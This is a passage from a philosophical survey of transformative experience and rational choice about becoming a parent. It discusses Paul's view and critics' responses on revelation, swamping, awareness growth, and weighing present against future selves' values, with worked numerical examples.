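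Bykvist accepts this approach for exotic fruit. Curiosity is a good reason to try durian if it is safe to eat and nothing else is at stake. But someone who says she had a child to find out how it felt will usually sound frivolous and self-absorbed. *Choosing to be changed* raises a similar objection, that choosing for revelation alone ignores moral reasons and a person's practical identity, which is roughly her sense of who she is and what she is committed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests Paul could reply that the moral objection applies equally to people who have children for their own happiness. That may be so, but it doesn't make curiosity a better reason. Paul replied in 2019 that she never meant to set moral values aside, and that they don't settle many of these choices.

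Another objection uses one of Paul's own arguments against her. She holds that the unknown value of what parenthood is like could be large enough to outweigh everything you do know about it, which philosophers call swamping. If so, it could also swamp the value of revelation, the discovery of what parenthood is like. Suppose that this discovery is worth 2 to you and remaining childless is worth 0. If you have no idea how good or bad parenthood would otherwise be, the 2 doesn't help you choose, because the rest could be worth −12. If you adopt the credences from Pettigrew's made-up adoption example, the discovery raises the expected utility of parenthood from −0.8 to 1.2, above that of remaining childless. But then you have already estimated the value of parenthood, which Paul says you can't do. Villiger says that nobody has yet given a reason why revelation should be exempt from swamping.

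It is also unclear what kind of value revelation has. If its value lies in how the discovery feels, you can't know that value beforehand, because you have never discovered what parenthood is like. Bykvist, who has tried both Vegemite and parenthood, reports that coming to know them felt quite different, which suggests that such discoveries don't all feel alike. If they are still similar enough for you to extrapolate from earlier discoveries, Bykvist says, you could just as well extrapolate to parenthood itself from sleepless nights, strong attachments and devotion to a vulnerable person, and you wouldn't need revelation.

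Alternatively, you may want to know what parenthood is like, without caring how it feels to find out. Bykvist thinks ordinary curiosity works this way. Some people want to know how durian tastes because they might like it, and others because they want to show they can stand it. This version avoids the problem of the unknown feeling, since you can tell in advance whether you are curious. But it makes revelation an ordinary consideration, to be weighed against money, morality and everything else, so you don't need to reframe the decision around it.

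Revelation also can't help you choose between two new lives. Someone who could either adopt a child or join a religious order will discover something whichever she picks. The philosopher Agnes Callard objects that if you value revelation for its own sake, you have no way of valuing one revelation more than another. Paul acknowledges that people face such choices and says they must choose to discover one kind of life over another, but this describes their problem without giving them a way to solve it. The couple in Paul's original example may well be in the same position, because they also don't know what it is like to be seventy and childless.

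### Reasons that don't depend on how it feels

Many critics think Paul puts too much weight on what a life feels like. Bykvist imagines a crystal ball that shows a man how happy and wealthy he would be as a parent, how pleasant parenthood would be, how it would affect his career and how happy his child would be. Most people would find this more than enough to judge the outcome. Bykvist and Stefánsson use the term "texture fetishist" for anyone who still couldn't judge it without knowing its exact experiential texture.

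Paul answers that if this is fetishism, everyone who refuses to ignore human feelings is guilty of it. She says that reading picture books to a toddler has a special quality when the child is your own, and that you can't know how you will respond to what you gain and lose until you have felt that attachment. But the man with the crystal ball does take feelings into account, since he knows how happy he would be and how pleasant his life would be. Paul's point about attachment explains why real people find these things hard to predict, but it doesn't explain why the man would need to know anything more.

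You can also weigh many considerations without knowing what having a child will be like. Friedman mentions whether you want to give someone life, whether there should be more people, whether having a child would make you a better person, and whether you can afford it. Bykvist adds the carbon emissions of the child and any descendants. Antti Kauppinen goes further, holding that subjective value is irrelevant to such choices. According to Villiger, Kauppinen thinks you should choose something objectively valuable that builds on your past efforts and fits your commitments. A couple who have fostered children for years might have this kind of reason to adopt.

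These reasons don't always favour one option. Dougherty and colleagues imagine that you would be happy and fulfilled either way, with the freedom to pursue your own projects or the joy of watching a child grow up. You may be unable to say which is better, or by how much. They point out that this can happen even when you have experienced both goods, so the difficulty doesn't come from the novelty of parenthood.

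Paul thinks known values can't settle the choice mainly because the unknown experience of parenthood might swamp them, however strong your commitments are. Villiger defends this position against Kauppinen and others in *Rational transformative decision-making*. He argues that the possibility of swamping never goes away, but that people who desire the new experience can control it by drawing on what they know from previous decisions about transformative outcomes they desired. This is more useful to someone who has emigrated, changed careers and married than to someone who has done none of these things.

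The swamping argument is weaker than it sounds, because a value that could outweigh everything else may be very unlikely to do so. Suppose you promised a dying friend that you would bring up her daughter, and keeping the promise is worth 15 to you. If the experience of parenthood is worth somewhere between −12 and 10, even the worst case leaves you with 3, which is better than the 0 you assign to remaining childless. An experience worth −50 would outweigh the promise, but if there is only a 10% chance of that and the experience is otherwise worth 0, the expected utility of keeping the promise is still 15 − 5 = 10. So the argument works only if you can't put any sensible limits on how good or bad the experience might be, or on how likely the extremes are. If that were true of every new experience, it would also be true of the shark attack, where Paul accepts that you can choose rationally.

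The known values can also be strong enough to settle the choice. The philosopher Rachel McKinnon discusses people considering a gender transition who are severely depressed and at risk of suicide. They may not know what life after transition will be like, but if the alternative is bad enough, choosing to transition can still be rational.

Reuter and Messerli (2018) found that subjective value often played only a minor part in people's decisions. *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions* offers an explanation for such results. People tend to give more weight to things they can know, so they may give little weight to what parenthood would be like even though they care about it very much. The paper's new experiments support the view that they do care. This helps Paul against critics who say she has misdescribed how people think, but it doesn't show that someone who decides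 on other grounds is making a mistake.

### Possibilities you can't yet conceive

Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, think Paul has found a real and unusual problem but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Ordinary decision theory assumes that you can list everything that might happen, even if you don't know what will. A prospective parent can't make such a list. She may discover a kind of tiredness she never knew existed, in which she can still function reasonably well. Or she may realise that her child's sociability affects how much she enjoys other people's company, something she had never thought to consider. Steele and Stefánsson call this awareness growth, an expansion of the ways a person thinks the world might be.

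Their model adds a "catch-all" to the list of things that might happen. It stands for whatever you haven't thought of. You can't describe it, but you can ask how a version of you who understood it, and was otherwise the same, would value the outcome. If you aren't sure, you take an average of the possible answers:

$$v(f(E)) = \sum_{i} P(v_i^+)\, v_i^+(f(E))$$

Here f(E) is the outcome of choosing option f if event E happens, and E can be the catch-all. Each vᵢ⁺ is a way your more aware self might value that outcome, P(vᵢ⁺) is your credence that she would value it that way, and v is the value you should give it now. This simple form holds only if you expect your awareness to grow without any other change in you and your credences about the events to stay the same, and you don't mind which of these values you end up with.

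Suppose you have a credence of 0.8 that parenthood will go in one of the ways you can describe, and those ways are worth 2 on average. Your remaining credence of 0.2 is in the catch-all. You think your more aware self is equally likely to value the catch-all outcome at 5 or at −15, so you value it at −5 now. The expected utility of having a child is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−5) = 0.6. If the bad surprise were worth −25 instead, the expected utility would be −0.4, which is worse than remaining childless if that is worth 0.

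The calculation resembles fine-graining, but here you are uncertain about the value of something you can't describe, and you need different evidence. Steele and Stefánsson suggest considering how surprises turned out in similar past decisions, since the unexpected may tend to be moderately good in some kinds of choice and bad in others. A prospective parent could also ask her friends what they had never thought of before they had children, and whether they were glad or sorry to find out. Steele and Stefánsson regard choosing on the basis of revelation as a last resort, because it reduces everything you can't foresee to how you feel about being surprised.

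They admit that the formula may rarely apply exactly. Observing similar people who are more aware than you may give you some idea of how you would value something you can't conceive of, but you might doubt that it can give you credences. They reply that your own experience of similar decisions gives you further evidence. But they want you to defer only to future selves who are more enlightened, not to ones who merely want different things. Every parent you could ask has learned something new and has probably also come to care about different things, and it is hard to tell which change explains what a parent tells you.

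## Choosing when the choice will change what you value

Suppose you had a perfect forecast of how you would feel on every day of your life as a parent, and on every day of your life without children. You might still not know what to do. The forecast might be that as a parent you will spend your evenings with a toddler instead of your friends and prefer it that way, even though you would hate it now. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, says that he has struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt, partly for this reason. He has watched friends become parents and come to value time with their child above time with their friends, and he thinks the same might happen to him. A better forecast of those evenings wouldn't settle whether he should judge them by the values he has now or by the ones he would have then.

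The problem personal transformation raises, as Bykvist puts it, is whether to consult your career-driven present self or the family-oriented person you expect to become.

### The contented vampire

Paul's vampire case shows why it isn't enough to ask whether you will be pleased with your choice afterwards. You have the chance to become a vampire, and your neighbour, who used to oppose the idea, has become one and now endorses it. She may be sincere, but the change gave her a vampire's values, and by those values being a vampire will look good whether or not she had reason to resist. If she once objected that vampires live on blood, her being content now doesn't show that the objection was wrong.

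Harman's warning about parents' gladness concerned love for a particular child. The vampire case shows that the same worry applies to any change that leads people to approve of it afterwards. The worry also matters for public policy. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a government may "nudge" citizens towards an option, for instance by enrolling them in a pension scheme unless they opt out, if the citizens will be better off by their own judgement. Paul and Sunstein have since raised the concern that if a nudge leads people into a personally transformative experience, they may approve of the nudge afterwards only because the experience changed their values. Pettigrew (2022) takes up this concern in *Nudging for changing selves*.

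Expected regret can be just as unhelpful. Pettigrew imagines Cheragh, who has had a novel in mind for five years and would regret either writing it or not writing it. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and the finished book would fall short of them. If she didn't write it, her standards would stay the same and she would wish she had. A prospective parent may have the opposite problem and be content with either choice.

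### Ullmann-Margalit's leap

Ullmann-Margalit denied that anyone can make a big decision rationally. As Chang (2015) explains in *Transformative Choices*, her reason is that a choice is rational only relative to the chooser's beliefs and desires, and a big decision replaces this "rationality base". Having a child may be the worse option relative to the old base and the better one relative to the new. You have no third base from which to judge which verdict is right, so you can only leap.

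*Big Decisions* includes the story of a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring when they became parents. Eventually he had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy. Before the birth he lacked a boring parent's preferences and wanted not to acquire them, but afterwards he had them and approved of having them. Ullmann-Margalit asks how anyone could judge whether he chose correctly, and on whose behalf they would be judging.

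Her practical advice is to make the change more gradual and keep it reversible. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a couple who live together before they marry. This is sensible, but it helps less with a first child, because you can't become a parent gradually or undo it afterward. Small steps also carry a risk, because if each one shifts your values slightly, you may end up approving of something you would have refused at the start.

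### Letting your present preferences decide

Chang thinks that Ullmann-Margalit gave up on rational choice too early, because standard decision theory already has an answer. You act on your current preferences, after taking into account everything you can find out about your future ones. Suppose you want to stay childless for your career, and then learn that many parents who felt the same way changed their minds. You might now prefer to take the risk. If you learned instead that you would be miserable as a parent and deceive yourself about it, you might want a child even less. On this view, changing values aren't a special problem for decision theory, and whether you should want to become a different sort of person is a question for ethics.

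The rule handles the vampire case easily. If the prospect horrifies you now, even after you consider the neighbour's contentment, you refuse. The rule works less well for an example from the Oxford University Press blog, in which someone offers you a year's pass to Disney World that becomes valid when you turn 80. If you love Disney World and consult only your present values, you will pay a high price for a pass you probably won't enjoy.

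A defender can reply that you surely also want, now, for your 80-year-old self to enjoy things, and most people do. But then the rule gives the right answer only because you happen to care about your older self, and someone who didn't care would make no mistake in buying the pass. Chang herself sees a danger in relying on whatever preferences a person has at the time, since this could make it rational to wreck all your other projects if those preferences favoured it.

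### Weighing your selves together

Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, suggests thinking of yourself as a corporate entity, made up of selves with different values. When you choose, you choose on behalf of all of them. The rule in his book gives each outcome a weighted average of the utilities that your past, present and future selves assign to it:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{S} p(A > S) \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{S,i}\, u_{S,i}(A \wedge S)$$

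Here u with subscripts S and i is your utility function at time i if S is the state of the world, and α is the weight of that self. The weights in each state add up to 1. The credences are your present ones. Pettigrew compares the case to deciding for a group. The members all want their beliefs to be true, so nobody can complain if you use your own credences once you have learned what you can from theirs, but they could complain if you used only your own utilities.

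Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A woman now values parenthood at 2 and childlessness at 8. If she has a child, she will come to value parenthood at 9. If she doesn't, she will come to value childlessness at 7. Give her present self a weight of w and her later self the rest:

$$\text{Parenthood: } 2w + 9(1 - w) = 9 - 7w$$

$$\text{Childlessness: } 8w + 7(1 - w) = 7 + w$$

Parenthood scores higher only if w is below 0.25. At a weight of 0.1 it scores 8.3 against 7.1 for childlessness, and at 0.5 it scores 5.5 against 7.5. The example leaves out her past selves and any uncertainty, but otherwise it follows Pettigrew's rule, which averages only over the selves who exist in a given state. The later parent's values therefore don't affect the score for childlessness, and the later childless woman's values don't affect the score for parenthood.

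The choice now depends on w. An earlier version of the theory, in *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, weights your present and future values differently for different kinds of value. For a passing pleasure, such as a trip to a water park, all that counts is how much you value it when it happens. For friendships and careers, your values at every moment from now on count, so those you hold for longer matter more. On a moral question, if you expect to become illiberal about immigration and can choose today the policy your country will have in 20 years, you should choose by your present values, because you regard the later ones as mistaken.

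Parenthood looks most like friendship. If the woman will keep her present values for two more years and hold her new ones for forty, then w is about 0.05 and she should have a child. Weighting values by years would be alarming in the vampire case, since a vampire's values, held for centuries, would outweigh almost anyone's present ones. The exception for moral values blocks that result, at least if your objection to drinking blood is moral. If you merely find it disgusting, the exception doesn't apply and the weighting still favors becoming a vampire.

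R. A. Briggs offers an alternative, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes as inspired by prudence. It favours the preferences you actually have over those you would have had if you had chosen differently, but it doesn't favour your present preferences over your later ones. So the fact that the woman's present self is making the decision doesn't justify a large w. The difficulty is that her choice determines which later preferences she will actually have, and in the example she would later be fairly content either way.

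### Do the selves use the same scale?

The calculation assumes that a 9 from the later parent means the same as a 9 from the present self. Measuring utility by gambles doesn't guarantee this, because you can assign any two numbers to a person's best and worst outcomes, as long as the best gets the higher one. Suppose we double all the later parent's utilities. She will make the same choices, but parenthood now scores 18 − 16w and wins whenever w is below about 0.65. If we halve them instead, parenthood scores 4.5 − 2.5w and loses at every weight.

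Pettigrew considers several ways of putting different selves' utilities on a common scale and finds problems with each. The economist John Harsanyi relied on empathy, arguing that you can compare two people's utilities if you can imagine being each of them well enough to say whose situation is better. In the parenthood case, you would have to judge whether losing your own job now is worse for you than your child losing theirs would be for you as a parent. But Paul argues that you can't put yourself in that parent's place.

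Another method scores everyone's worst outcome 0 and their best outcome 1. Pettigrew objects with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrifying outcomes. Suppose a lemon ice cream starts at 0.5 for Michael, and he then imagines something as far below his old worst outcome as his best is above it. The ice cream's score rises to 0.75, though he likes it no more than before.

You could also look for things whose value hasn't changed. Aneri, another of Pettigrew's characters, is deciding whether to join the police, and will value conformity more if she does. Presumably she will like chocolate ice cream as much as ever, but she never gets it on its own. She gets it as a police officer or as a conservation officer, and she will come to value those lives differently. At most, the gap in value between a life with chocolate ice cream and the same life with vanilla stays the same.

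Comparing gaps is more promising, and Pettigrew's own remedy, the "matching intervals solution", is meant to put the selves' utility functions on a common scale. But a common scale needs a shared zero as well as a shared unit, and matching a single gap fixes only the unit. If we add 3 to all the later parent's utilities, every gap between them stays the same, but parenthood's score rises to 12 − 10w and is the highest whenever w is below about 0.45.

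Paul doubts that anyone can make these comparisons well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare supports her. Pettigrew describes a related puzzle. Some people who suffer a calamity soon report much the same well-being as before. They may value their lives just as much, or they may have learned how bad things can get and now rate their lives on a wider scale. A parent's glowing report could also reflect a change of scale. But any theory that gives your future preferences some weight needs comparisons of this kind, and rough ones are often enough. You can know that dropping a hobby would mildly disappoint you now and that losing a child would devastate you later, even without an agreed unit.

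Paul also objects that Pettigrew treats your future self as a third party. People who save for retirement usually think of the future pensioner as themselves, not as someone else with whom they are compromising. This is a fair complaint about how the theory describes deliberation, but it doesn't support relying on present preferences alone, which would ignore the pensioner's preferences entirely.

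### Improvement or corruption

Apart from Pettigrew's early exception for moral values, none of these rules takes account of whether the new values are better or worse than the old ones. In a case from Derek Parfit, a young Russian socialist expects to inherit a fortune and wants to give it to the peasants, but fears he will have lost his ideals by then. So, as Chang tells it, he makes a contract that only his wife can revoke, and gets her to agree never to revoke it. He also asks her to think of him as no longer existing if he loses his ideals.

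The young man's solution assumes that he is the real one and the older man an impostor. Christine Korsgaard objects that this solution forces his wife to wrong either her young husband or the older one. Chang adds that an older man who has met his duties to charity isn't irrational for wanting to keep his money. She also sees no reason to think your childless self is more truly you than the parent you might become.

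Sometimes you can identify corruption in advance. Homer's Ulysses knows the Sirens' song will temporarily derange him and sink his ship, so he has himself tied to the mast. In *The Paradox of Empathy*, Paul changes the story so that nobody can settle whether the song does harm. Everyone who has heard it is permanently different and says it revealed something profound, while everyone else thinks the listeners have lost their judgement. Ulysses would like to imagine the experience before he decides, but imagining it accurately would expose him to the change he fears.

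The paradox is that a commitment to truth requires you to take unfamiliar points of view seriously, but doing so may change how you weigh evidence. Paul also describes a moral version, in which compassion requires you to understand people whose outlook might change your moral judgement. The risk of being changed in this way gives an atheist, for example, a reason to refuse to imagine faith from the inside. The risk is smaller for a prospective parent, because imagining parenthood does not make someone a parent.

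If the fear that an experience will corrupt your values were always a good reason to refuse it, nobody could change their mind about anything important. Schwenkler (2020), in *Risking Belief*, rejects both this kind of dogmatism and the idea that you should always be open to having your mind changed. An agent who infiltrates an extremist group is right to worry that its ideas will start to seem reasonable. Schwenkler quotes Paul's question about where to draw the line between learning from an experience and having it control your preferences. Parenthood probably involves both. A father may put his child first because he has seen how much the child needs him, and that need is real even if hormones helped him see it.

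Agnes Callard's account of aspiration explains how someone can have a reason to pursue something whose value she can't yet fully appreciate. Someone who wants to appreciate wine can't yet taste what an expert tastes. She has only a vague idea of what is good about it, but that gives her a provisional reason, which Callard calls "proleptic", to keep tasting and learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Callard thinks that becoming a parent is often like this. By the time a couple decide to have a child, they may have spent years thinking and learning about it, and the decision is one moment in a longer change.

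Unlike the man who dreaded becoming boring, an aspiring parent already wants to acquire a parent's values. She is more like Pettigrew's Giang, who takes everything seriously, wishes he valued frivolity a little more, and plans to spend time with a friend who gets the balance right. For people like them, the conflict between present and future values is much milder. But aspiration doesn't guarantee that the new values are good, since people can also work patiently at becoming fanatics. Nor does aspiration help someone who feels no pull towards parenthood but has good evidence that she would love it.

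Chang attributes the change to the choice itself. She thinks that for many people, having a child and remaining childless are "on a par", meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equal. If they were equal, a small bonus such as a part-time nanny would make having a child the better option, but often it doesn't. Chang argues that when your existing reasons leave two options on a par, you can commit yourself to one of them, for example by committing to the bond between parent and child. The commitment creates a new reason, and you become someone who has most reason to have a child. If you go along with your friends or choose arbitrarily, you create no such reason.

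Many philosophers doubt that anyone can create reasons by an act of will, since this seems to let people justify whatever they like. Chang answers that existing reasons always come first. If having a child would make you suicidal, no commitment can make it the right choice. Presumably, you also can't make it right to become a vampire by committing to it, if vampires prey on people. Chang's account also requires you to be able to tell that your options are on a par. The woman who values parenthood at 2 and childlessness at 8 doesn't see them that way, so the account could help her only if she first accepted that her present values misjudge the options.
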